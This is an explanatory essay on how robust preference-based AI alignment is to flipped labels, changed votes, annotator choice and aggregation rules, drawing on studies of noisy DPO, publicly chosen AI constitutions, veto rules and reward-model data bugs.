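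Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each label its own reliability weight (1 − ε in the equation). A label with a weight of 1 is used as given, one with a weight of 1/2 is ignored and one with a weight of 0 is reversed. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, so RW-DPO changes only labels that clearly conflict with the model's predictions. They compared it with several other methods, including PLC-DPO, which estimates whether each pair is correct, flipped or tied. As before, 50% means as good as standard DPO on unaltered labels.

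| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Random flips seem to barely affect the last two methods, but not because the methods find the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the unflipped ones. With 20% of labels flipped, it flagged roughly 1,200 of the 3,970 flipped labels and 1,900 unflipped ones. PLC-DPO did no better than chance at directing its corrections to flipped labels, yet it performed as well as RW-DPO. Both also beat standard DPO without any added flips, so part of their advantage must come from something other than correcting those flips.

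Having only one label per pair also limits what any method can find, because people sometimes prefer the answer with the lower score, and one label isn't enough to tell such a choice from a flip. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true scores would misclassify 27% of labels at a score difference of one point and 5% at three points, if flipped and correct labels were equally common. Identifying every flip among n labels requires score differences on the order of log n. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, that is about 12 points, so people's preferences would have to be nearly unanimous on every pair.

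In their simulations of a linear reward model with random flips, RW-DPO reduced the overall error in the weight vector from 0.632 to 0.381 but hardly changed the error in its direction. The vector's direction determines the order of the answers and its length determines the size of the reward differences, so the correction mainly improved the size of those differences.

| Flips in the simulation | DPO | RW-DPO | DPO with correct labels |
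|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| Tied to an irrelevant feature | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
| Only on clear pairs | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

The table shows the error in direction. RW-DPO mainly restored the size of the reward differences, which matters less than the order. It substantially improved the direction only when the flips were in clear pairs, where flips are easiest to recognise.

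A method can reduce accuracy if it assumes the wrong kind of error. Cho and colleagues tested Dr. DPO, which guards against unreliable labels in general. With random flips, it was always more accurate than DPO. With 20% flips favouring shorter answers, it was 49.2% accurate, compared with 54.3% for DPO. At 40%, its accuracy fell to 44.9%, so it preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one. Their own method gives less weight to pairs whose score difference shrinks sharply after a small change to the model, and it was the most accurate under both kinds of flips.

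New labels provide information that a correction formula can't. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI model label all the pairs, trained a reward model on the result, and asked people to check mainly the pairs where the reward model disagreed with its training labels. After several rounds, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. The approach relies on the first labels being mostly right. If the AI model makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns it too and agrees with the wrong labels, so people are unlikely to check them.

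## How many votes would change a publicly chosen set of AI principles?

In the best-documented case, one vote out of 38,252 was probably enough to replace a statement on the list of principles. But the AI model trained on the list would have behaved almost the same, and several decisions the organisers made by hand affected the list more than any single vote could.

### Principles as candidates

A constitution for an AI model is a list of instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on such a list, a grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle. The model in training then learns from these choices.

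Developers have usually written their AI's principles themselves. Bachmann and colleagues propose treating the choice of principles as a multiwinner election, in which the candidates are values and the winning committee is the constitution. They argue that the rules and fairness conditions from research on committees are a good way to design and evaluate the process, but they don't recommend a particular rule.

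Committee margins apply more directly to publicly chosen principles than to leaderboards or reward models, because people vote on the principles themselves and the result is a set of them. The margin is the fewest votes that would change which principles are chosen.

### What was one vote worth?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, had 1,002 US adults help pick rules for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues (not the team that studied leaderboards) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. After moderation, 275 statements remained, with an average of about 139 votes each.

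Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the groups' agreement rates:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Polis estimates each rate as the number of agreements plus 1, divided by the number of votes plus 2. A statement with no votes therefore starts at 1/2, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*.

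Multiplying the groups' agreement rates makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one. Suppose 90 people from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one vote on two statements. If 85% of each group agree with the first statement, it scores about 0.72. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with the second, it scores about 0.67, although slightly more people support it overall.

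The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. The statement with 85% agreement in both groups is almost exactly at this cut-off, so it illustrates how much one vote mattered. If one person in the smaller group no longer agrees, the score falls by 0.85/51, or about 0.017. In the larger group, the same change lowers it by 0.85/92, or about 0.009. Disagreeing and passing have the same effect, as long as passes count as votes.

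A single vote was probably worth slightly more than these averages. The 38,252 votes from 1,002 people come to about 38 each, but the published average is 34, so the total probably includes votes from participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid. The group sizes used to calculate the split of 90 and 49 votes (708 and 386 people) also come from the data before this removal. Statements that participants added late may have had far fewer than the average of 139 votes.

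Whether one vote could change the list depends on how close together the scores were near the cut-off. The median score was 0.70 and the highest was 0.96, so about 137 statements, half the total, were between the two. If they were evenly spread, neighbouring statements would be about 0.002 apart, and one lost agreement in the smaller group would move a statement down about nine places. Four well-chosen votes could replace about four statements, and sixteen could replace about eight. The real scores weren't evenly spread, but one vote would still be enough to change the list unless the gap at the cut-off was unusually large. The project has published its anonymised votes, so anyone can replace this estimate with an exact count.

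A whole ballot could have a somewhat larger effect. By the same estimate, about 18 statements were within 0.017 of the cut-off. Each participant voted on roughly one statement in seven or eight, so a typical ballot included two or three of those statements.

If the groups stay the same, changing one vote affects only one statement's score and can replace at most one statement, as in plain approval voting. But the groups also depend on the votes, because Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map of opinions and divides the map into clusters. If a changed vote moves a participant into the other cluster, that person's other votes move with them, and dozens of scores change slightly. The number of groups matters even more, since a statement with 85% agreement in each of three groups would score only 0.61. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the measure can vary significantly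 with the choice of groups.

Which participants happened to see a statement affected its score more than any single vote did. If Polis had shown the statement in the illustration to a different random seventh of the participants, its score would typically have changed by about 0.05. On the even-spread estimate, about 25 of the selected statements were within that distance of the cut-off. Many statements near the cut-off were effectively tied, so the list could have looked rather different without anybody changing their mind.

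### Decisions that mattered more than a vote

Huang and colleagues describe their choices in unusual detail, so we can compare the effect of those choices with the effect of a vote. The figure for the lower cut-off again assumes evenly spread scores.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| One person changes one vote | At most one statement replaced, if the groups stay the same |
| Cut-off at 0.70 instead of 0.723 | About 12 more statements |
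| A list of 58 principles instead of 75 | 17 fewer principles |
| Three similar statements kept separate | One idea counts three times |
| No moderation | About 850 more statements to vote on |

The number 95 came from Anthropic's constitution, which at the time contained 95 distinct ideas in 58 principles. The researchers matched it because they expected their training method to work best with a list of similar length. They mention that they could have matched the number of principles instead, or used every statement and weighted it by its score. The count of 95 also required people to judge by hand where one idea ended and the next began.

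Merging duplicates then reduced the public's 95 ideas to 75 principles. For example, three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. If training uses all principles equally often, an idea that appears three times has three times the influence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 blog post about the project that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved the majority's opinions. They merged the duplicates partly because participants might have repeated an idea without seeing that someone else had already proposed it, and they say they aren't sure they made the right trade-off.

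Moderation had the greatest potential effect, because voters can't choose a statement they never see. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the Collective Intelligence Project removed about three-quarters of them. Many of those were duplicates or nonsense, but some removals were harder to judge. For instance, the moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the ability to report anything. They also rewrote some statements, such as "Never sexually harass", which became "The AI should never sexually harass users". This edit may be why the final constitution has a principle on sexual harassment.

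None of this means that the researchers manipulated the result. They set the moderation criteria in advance, and two or three people independently separated and merged the ideas before agreeing on a version. But a margin that counts only votes treats the list of candidates and the number of seats as fixed, and here the organisers decided both.

### Would the model behave differently?

Replacing one principle changes the committee, but it may have little effect on what the principles require overall. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists all 75 principles, and many of them still overlap after the merging. One is to choose the most respectful response, and another is to choose the one that treats humans with respect and dignity. One is to choose a response that is "as truthful as possible", and several others are about honesty,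 accuracy or facts. If a vote had removed one of these, the others would still have required nearly the same things.

A much larger change to the list of principles also had modest effects. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's, and the two constitutions shared about half of their concepts.

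| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score from human raters) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |

The harmlessness scores differed by 22 Elo points, so the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. The models differed most clearly on social bias, where the public model did better in all nine categories. They also handled some controversial questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists agree it was real, while the other declined to answer.

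Exchanging half of the concepts changed so little on most tests that exchanging one principle out of 75 would probably have no detectable effect. But the tests may understate the effect. The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles, and in their blog post they call this a likely mistake. They also had no direct test of how well a model follows its constitution.

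The same list can also lead to different decisions. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a list of principles to predict which of two answers people prefer. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a model chose an answer under each principle separately, and the majority choice became the prediction. The two methods agreed on only 73% of the pairs, or 78% after the researchers improved the principles.

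The choice of language model also matters. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, their judgements of which answer it favoured matched 73% of the time, compared with 81% for judgements from the same model. A public vote therefore decides which principles enter the constitution, but not which one prevails when helpfulness conflicts with caution. Huang and colleagues selected each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

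### Principles from choices and reasons

Clifford and colleagues started from recorded choices between answers and didn't ask anyone to vote on principles. They had a language model suggest principles that could explain the choices, then built a list of 30 by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved how well the majority vote reproduced those choices.

This favours principles that complement each other. Suppose the list already has a principle for choosing detailed answers. A principle for choosing long answers might be just as accurate on its own, but it would mostly make the same mistakes. A less accurate principle about tone could be a better addition if it gets right some of the cases that the first principle gets wrong.

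In this method the recorded choices act as the voters, so changes are best counted in flipped labels. Each principle added to the list depends on the ones before it, as under the greedy approval rules, so one flipped label that changes the first principle could change all the later ones. The new list may be no worse, since Clifford and colleagues found that lists with quite different contents can reproduce people's choices equally well. A language model applying the list reproduced only about 65% of the choices, where guessing would give 50%.

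A recorded choice is also weak evidence of why somebody made it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one because the shorter one's request to rephrase the question "in English" seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice could easily infer a principle in favour of detail.

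Their method therefore uses people's written reasons for their choices and general statements about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites these texts as principles, an algorithm groups similar ones, and the model summarises each group. The method scores principles drawn from reasons by how well they predict people's choices. It favours the general statements closest to the centre of the collection, as a rough substitute for consensus. The smallest meaningful change is one person's written statement, and its effect depends on the grouping and the summaries.

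In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for general use. They also found it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. This challenges at least the simplest form of the committee model, because coherence and pluralism are properties of a whole list and adding up separate scores can't capture them. A popular principle can make the list worse by contradicting the others. Rules that score whole committees could take this into account, but under those rules one change may replace every member.

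### OpenAI's ranked answers

OpenAI used rankings to revise its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

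OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy, planned product changes and risks that a single conversation doesn't reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. It adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

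Swap margins apply only to the start of this process. About 17 people judged each prompt, and ordering the answers by their average position gives the Borda ranking. If the best answer averages about half a place ahead of the next, it leads by roughly nine points, and the next answer would need five to nine adjacent swaps to draw level. After that, no fixed rule determines how the rankings affect the Model Spec, so the number of votes that would have changed it is undefined, even for someone with all the data. A hundred swaps might have no effect if the reviewers reject the proposal, and a researcher might draft a new proposal because of one persuasive explanation.

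In the same exercise, participants rated six prepared criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add and rate their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria for 986 prompts, about 15 per prompt. They also made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that neither repeat nor contradict each other.

One person's influence on these committees depends heavily on how many people rate each criterion. If 17 people rate a prepared criterion and one of them changes a 10 to a 0, the average falls by about 0.6. The same change to a criterion that a participant added lowers the average by 10, because nobody else rated it. Human review and the merging of similar criteria probably reduce this imbalance in the short version of the list. For scores based on the full list, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each average by the fourth root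 of the number of raters, which gives an average of 17 ratings about twice the weight of a single rating.

Because the selected criteria can't contradict each other, one change can also replace several of them. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion requires a clear, one-sided stance, while others require arguments on both sides, or neutrality unless the evidence is overwhelming. If the criterion requiring a one-sided stance rose to the top, a method that fills the places in order of rating would have to leave out every criterion that conflicts with it.

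Yet in a follow-up study of 140 prompts, the full list and the short list, which left out roughly 11 of the 15 criteria, ordered pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time. They also predicted people's preferences about equally well. This is more evidence that a different list can behave in much the same way.

### Rules without a fixed number of seats

A constitution doesn't need exactly 95 ideas. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules that can accept any number of options, including all or none. Each voter ranks the options and says which are acceptable.

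The simplest of these rules accepts every principle that at least a fixed share of voters find acceptable. A principle that drops below the threshold leaves the list and is not replaced. The margin is the smallest number of votes that would move any principle across the threshold. With 139 voters and a threshold of 80%, a principle needs 112 votes, so if any principle has 111 or 112, a single vote can change the list.

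A threshold gives no special protection to a minority with strong objections, so Dong and colleagues also study a rule they call the disapproval veto core. It lets a group block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and rank it low enough. Larger groups can block more options. Suppose 20 people judge ten principles. Five of them, a quarter, can block a principle they all find unacceptable if they all prefer the same eight or more principles to it, since eight is more than three-quarters of the list. If one of the five comes to accept it, the remaining four need nine such principles. So if all five rank the same principle last and the disputed one ninth, and everyone else accepts the disputed one, the five can block it, but the remaining four can't once one member comes to accept it.

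A variant, the approval-weighted veto core, compares the group's size with the number of people who accept the option. This gives small groups slightly more power and guarantees that at least half the voters accept each option that passes. Under both versions, an adjacent swap that leaves the approvals unchanged can affect only the two options swapped, since every other option still has the same options ranked above it.

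These rules sometimes accept different answers in practice. Dong and colleagues tested them on 319 of the CoVal prompts, using each prompt's four answers as the options. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. In 52 cases, the disapproval veto core accepted an answer that fewer than half of the participants found acceptable.

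Dong and colleagues combine the approval-weighted veto core with another rule to exclude options that are clearly worse than others. If at least one option is acceptable to everyone, the combined rule rejects all the options that aren't. This can make the result very fragile. Suppose five people judge four principles. Four of them each reject a different principle, which they rank last, and the fifth accepts all four. The combined rule accepts every principle. If one person then drops their objection, the principle they had rejected becomes acceptable to everyone, and the rule rejects the other three.

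That may be reasonable if somebody will later choose just one of the accepted options, as with four answers to the same prompt. But the principles in a constitution are supposed to work together, so unanimous support for honesty is no reason to remove privacy.

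## When does a count of swaps mislead about annotators and stakeholders?

The robustness radius assumes that every voter has ranked every candidate, and it holds the candidates, voters and voting rule fixed. Annotators rarely rank every candidate, and a developer chooses the candidates, the annotators and the rule. A result can therefore have a large radius and still depend on whom the developer asked, which answers those people saw, or how the developer combined their choices.

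### Votes that nobody cast

Most annotators judge a few pairs of answers and never produce a ranking. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) model the usual arrangement by picking one annotator at random for each question to give one judgement. Suppose an annotator has judged only two pairs, preferring A to B and C to D. Six rankings of the four answers fit those labels. If the annotator's ranking is A > B > C > D, two of the three possible adjacent swaps would reverse a recorded label. If it is A > C > B > D, none would. The data determine how many label flips a change would take, but not how many swaps, because nobody knows which ranking the annotator has in mind, or whether there is one.

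Missing votes may also leave the result unsettled. Suppose ten people vote to choose two of four principles, and some haven't judged all four.

| Principle | Approve | Reject | Not judged | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7–8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5–6 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3–6 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1–3 |

Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, call a committee possible if it wins under at least one way of filling in the missing votes, and necessary if it wins under all of them. Here A and B lead, but {A, B} is possible but not necessary, because C could still reach six approvals while B stays at five. D can't win a place whatever the missing votes are, so there is no need to ask anyone else about D. If one of the three people who haven't judged C rejects it, {A, B} is certain to win or tie. If two reject it,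 {A, B} is certain to win alone.

Under plain approval voting, it is easy to check whether a committee could win. The check becomes NP-complete if voters have ranked the principles they are unsure about but haven't said where the acceptable ones end, because approving one principle then means approving everything above it. Incomplete rankings can also make checking hard. *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2020) shows that for a fixed number of seats, a fast algorithm can tell whether a candidate is certain of a seat under rules such as k-Borda. But telling whether a candidate could still win is NP-complete under Borda even with one seat. According to *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014), this problem stays NP-complete for some scoring rules even if each voter has left at most a fixed number of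 pairs unordered.

For sparse data, the worst case over all missing votes is of little use. In the 2023 vote on principles for a chatbot, 1,002 people voted on 275 statements, and each statement received 139 votes on average. That leaves about 863 missing votes per statement, more than enough to lift any statement above any other. If statements are ranked by their number of agreements, practically any set of 95 could have been the committee. Any conclusion requires assuming that the people who saw a statement resemble those who didn't, which is reasonable if the platform showed statements at random.

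One way to handle incomplete rankings is to fill them in using other people's votes. Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Practice*, did this for 1,070 Scottish council elections, in which only 13% of ballots were complete and 58% ranked fewer candidates than there were seats. They extended each short ballot based on how longer ballots that began the same way continued. Their proportionality results changed little. For instance, the share of elections in which every possible committee met a basic standard of proportionality fell from 27.5% to 21.8%. But they didn't measure margins, and the method needs thousands of voters who rank the same few candidates, while annotators spread over thousands of prompts overlap far less.

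It is often better to ask a few more questions where they matter. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (2026) describes a line of research on collecting just enough preferences to determine the winners. In the example above, the preferences to collect are the three missing votes on C. If nobody can collect those votes, one option is to choose the committee with the smallest worst-case regret, an approach by Lu and Boutilier that Imber and Kimelfeld mention. In the worst case, {A, B} is one approval short of the best committee and {A, C} is three short, so {A, B} is the safer choice.

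### One cause, many wrong labels

The radius doesn't depend on why votes are wrong, but anyone who infers from a radius of 20 that a change is unlikely is assuming that mistakes are independent. A single fault can easily produce 20 mistakes that all help the same candidate, which would rarely happen if the mistakes were independent.

The scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset is an example. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced the dataset, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 wrote a critique of every answer before scoring it. When the data company Argilla sorted the preferred answers by score, it found bad ones at the top, with highly negative critiques but the maximum overall score of 10. It identified hundreds of these cases and then narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples, which is about 3% of the prompts at most. Random errors at that rate would do little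 harm, but these errors all favoured bad answers, and an answer with the maximum score nearly always becomes the preferred one.

The bug accounts for only a small part of what changed afterwards. Instead of waiting for corrected scores, Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. This changed the preferred answer in about half of the cases. Wu attributes a change of nearly half to fixing the bug, but by Argilla's account most of it must come from the new scoring method. The choice between two reasonable scores therefore affected about 30,000 preferences, roughly 15 times as many as the bug did.

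That choice can also be a choice between values. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing several ratings to one verdict forces a choice between helpfulness and safety whenever the more helpful answer is the less safe one. The resulting label isn't wrong, but an equally careful developer could have recorded the opposite one, and would have done so for every prompt with the same conflict.

Argilla found the bug by comparing two records of the same judgement, the score and the critique. Checking the highest and lowest scores this way takes little work. To test the effect of faults that nobody has found yet, a developer can simulate flips in blocks, such as all the labels from one annotator, one week or one version of the labelling software. The earlier experiments with flips that favour shorter answers are of this kind. Those flips reduced accuracy by more than random flips did, even when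 there were twice as many random flips.

### Hesitation or disagreement?

A flip count also doesn't distinguish an annotator who clicked the wrong button from one who holds a minority view. Pooled labels often contain too little information to tell them apart. Suppose two annotators judge the same pair of answers many times, and 60% of their labels favour A. This could happen because both find the choice hard and pick A 60% of the time, or because one nearly always picks A and the other picks it only 20% of the time.

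| | Both hesitate | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's lead for A, in Bradley–Terry points | 0.4 | 10 |
| Second annotator's lead for A | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Average lead | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Share of labels for A | 60% | 60% |

The data are the same in both columns, but the average strength of preference differs tenfold, and the difference would grow without limit as the first annotator's preference became stronger. This is one reason comparisons alone can't always reveal an average benefit. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the problem can arise with just two annotators and two answers.

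Correcting the 40% of labels for B makes the result more accurate if they are slips, but wrongly removes a minority from the vote if they are its sincere judgments. Training methods that discount labels to which the model assigns a low probability run the same risk, since a sincere minority's labels also get a low probability.

A developer can easily tell the two cases apart by recording who gave each label and repeating some questions. In the first case, an annotator who picks A 60% of the time gives the same answer twice in only 52% of repeated pairs. In the second, the first annotator almost always repeats their answer and the other does so 68% of the time. Disagreements that persist when the same people answer again are differences in view, so a simulation of errors should not change them.

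### New answers without new votes

In the earlier example with colours, adding navy put blue ahead of red although nobody had changed a vote. Under k-Borda, each new answer c gives an existing answer one win for every annotator who prefers it to c. If $w_{ac}$ annotators prefer *a* to c and $w_{pc}$ prefer *p* to c, *a*'s lead over *p* changes by

$$w_{ac} - w_{pc}.$$

Suppose *a* leads *p* by 40 wins, 60 annotators prefer *a* to *c*, and 90 prefer *p* to *c*. Adding a near-copy of *c* reduces the lead by 30, so two copies put *p* ahead. It would take at least 20 label flips to close the same gap. Adding an answer that everybody ranks last doesn't change the lead, because it gives all the others the same number of wins.

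Procaccia and colleagues tested whether giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours limits the effect of near-copies. Their test used language models as annotators and answers to a single prompt. Near-copies shifted the standard reward model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

Weighting doesn't help if an extra answer changes the judgements themselves. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, found this in AI models that judge generated images. They showed each judge three good images for a prompt and a fourth that the same judge considered worse than the two leading candidates. They then replaced the fourth image up to 50 times and checked whether the winner stayed the same. Across five judges, the winner depended on the choice of fourth image in 34–46% of the sets. When the 50 additions were near-identical versions of one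 worse image, the winner changed in only 9–18% of the sets, which measures the judges' ordinary noise. Each judge's difference between the two rates was 22–31 percentage points. For the one judge with this figure reported, the added image itself won in only 0.1% of trials, so nearly all the changes in winner were among the original three images.

Chang and colleagues' remedy, Swap-Pair, shows the judge two images at a time. It presents each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the image that comes first, then applies a rule from the study of tournaments. One image covers another if it beats that image and everything that image beats. Swap-Pair removes all covered images and ranks the rest by wins.

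Removing covered images matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and A wins on a tie-break. A new image D beats A but loses to B and C. Counting wins now puts B and C ahead of A, because both beat D. But C covers D, so Swap-Pair removes D first and A still wins. Chang and colleagues prove that adding a covered image never changes the winner if the answers about each pair stay fixed. The drawback is that a group of eight images takes 56 questions instead of one.

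Chang and colleagues note that people sometimes change their preference between two options when a third appears. Annotators who compare two answers at a time never see a third. Those who rank four answers together, as OpenAI's participants did, might order two of them differently alongside other answers, and no count of swaps in the recorded rankings would reveal this.

### Another panel, another rule

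Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, measured how much the choice of annotators can matter. They used PRISM, a dataset that includes its raters' demographics, and drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 people by sortition, a lottery with quotas used to select citizens' assemblies. The panel roughly matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They trained one copy of a language model on the panel's comparisons, one on everybody's, and one on everybody's with each rater weighted by their chance of being on the panel. They trained a fourth copy on comparisons from a ready-made US sample of 230 raters. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on the 75 principles of the 2023 public constitution.

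| Comparison | Share of wins for the first model |
|---|---|
| Panel against everybody | 61.8% |
| Panel against the US sample | 57.6% |
| Everybody, weighted, against everybody | 52.0% |

Six ways of combining the judge's rankings, including Borda, Copeland and Bradley–Terry, put the models in the same order. The choice of annotators did affect the result in this study.

It is less clear that demographic balance explains the panel's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If balance were the main cause, we would expect the weighted model to gain about as much as the panel's model, but it gained far less. The rest of the advantage may come from the particular 145 people, only 56 of whom were in the US, or from repeated training on a tenth of the data. When Sana and colleagues shortened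 the training so that the models changed by equal amounts, the advantage shrank only a little. Drawing several panels and training on each would show how much of the advantage was luck.

The choice of rule often changes the result in real elections too. Bardal and colleagues applied five rules to the same Scottish ballots, usually with six to nine candidates for three or four seats. Scotland's version of STV and Meek's version chose different committees in 10% of the elections, Scottish STV and SNTV in 26%, and SNTV and sequential ranked-choice voting in 56%. Sequential ranked-choice voting fills each seat with a separate instant-runoff count and favours majorities. From the same 5,132 ballots in one Midlothian ward in 2012, Scottish STV gave the last seat to a Green candidate, while Meek's version gave it to a second Labour candidate. A margin calculated for one version doesn't account for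 changes caused by using the other.

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, suggest choosing between rules by splitting the evaluators into two random halves, applying every acceptable rule to both, and picking the rule whose two results differ least on average. The idea comes partly from peer review. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2014 and 2021, two panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed on more than half of the accepted ones.

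Comparing random halves is also an easy way to estimate how much a result depends on the panel, but it can't reveal a bias that the whole pool shares, because both halves have it. Consistency alone isn't enough reason to choose a rule either. Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all candidates and all evaluators alike, but even the most consistent of those may neglect minorities.

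### From labels to behaviour

In an election with fixed candidates, a flipped label changes two totals. In a reward model it changes the weights, and with them the scores of answers that nobody has compared. For a linear reward, flipping a label in which *a* beat *b* changes the lead of any other answer c over d by about

$$-(x_c - x_d)\cdot H^{-1}(x_a - x_b),$$

where each x is an answer's list of features and H measures how much information the comparisons contain, as in the formula for leaderboards. A language model can produce an endless variety of answers, so some pair will nearly always be close enough to a tie for one flip to reverse it. The fewest flips that change the order of some pair is then one, which is correct but useless. A meaningful margin needs a fixed set of test prompts and answers, and a threshold such as a different top answer for 5% of the prompts.

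Large changes in the labels can also have little effect on behaviour. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* compares an existing model, Zephyr, with Notus, which Argilla trained with the same recipe, changing only the preference data to its new UltraFeedback preferences. Although the preferred answer was different in half of the cases, the two models scored 7.30 and 7.34 on MT-Bench, and Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, another test of chat answers, against 90.6% for Zephyr. The differences were larger on some other tests. Notus did better at school maths (15.2 against 12.7) and worse on a test of truthfulness (54.4 against 57.4), although the training data contained prompts from the truthfulness test. Whether the new labels changed the model therefore depends on which behaviour the developer cares about.

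### How to report a margin

These problems suggest a procedure for anyone who publishes a selection based on human judgements:

1. Name the outcome and the unit of change, such as the two selected answers and one flipped label.
2. Find the closest boundary, which is the selected and unselected pair that would take the fewest changes to reverse.
3. Compute that number exactly, or give a lower and an upper bound. A search that finds a harmful set of changes provides only an upper bound.
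4. Simulate errors at a measured rate, first independently and then in blocks with a shared cause.
5. Leave the votes alone and vary the panel, the rule and the set of candidates.

In an invented example, 100 annotators each compare all six pairs of four answers, and a developer keeps the best two. Each row of the table shows how many annotators prefer that row's answer to each of the others.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Wins |
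|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 65 | 70 | 195 |
| B | 40 | – | 48 | 80 | 168 |
| C | 35 | 52 | – | 60 | 147 |
| D | 30 | 20 | 40 | – | 90 |

A Bradley–Terry fit selects A and B. The smallest gap between a selected and an unselected option is B's 21-win lead over C, so changing the selection takes at least 11 flips, or 1.8% of the 600 labels. If every annotator's choices are consistent with a ranking, changing all the labels of four to six annotators would also be enough.

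As noted earlier, people who judged the same answers three days apart had an implied error rate of 20%. Adding independent errors at that rate flips about 120 labels, but C overtakes B only about 12% of the time. Errors that share a cause can change the ranking with far fewer flips. If the labelling page preselects C whenever it appears and 11 annotators never change the selection, about 17 labels flip, which on average is enough to put C ahead.

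The result can change without any annotator making an error. If annotators' rankings vary about as much as random ones, a new panel of 100 from the same pool would put C ahead about 12% of the time. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, the rule becomes Copeland and selects A and C, because 52 annotators prefer C to B. If D had not been on the list, B would lead C by 88 wins to 87, and one swap would reverse their order.

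A keeps its place in all of these variations except a few in every thousand random ones, so the developer can safely report A as selected and second place as open. More labels won't necessarily settle second place. B's lead over C comes almost entirely from beating D more often than C does, and the developer has to decide whether that is a good reason to prefer B.
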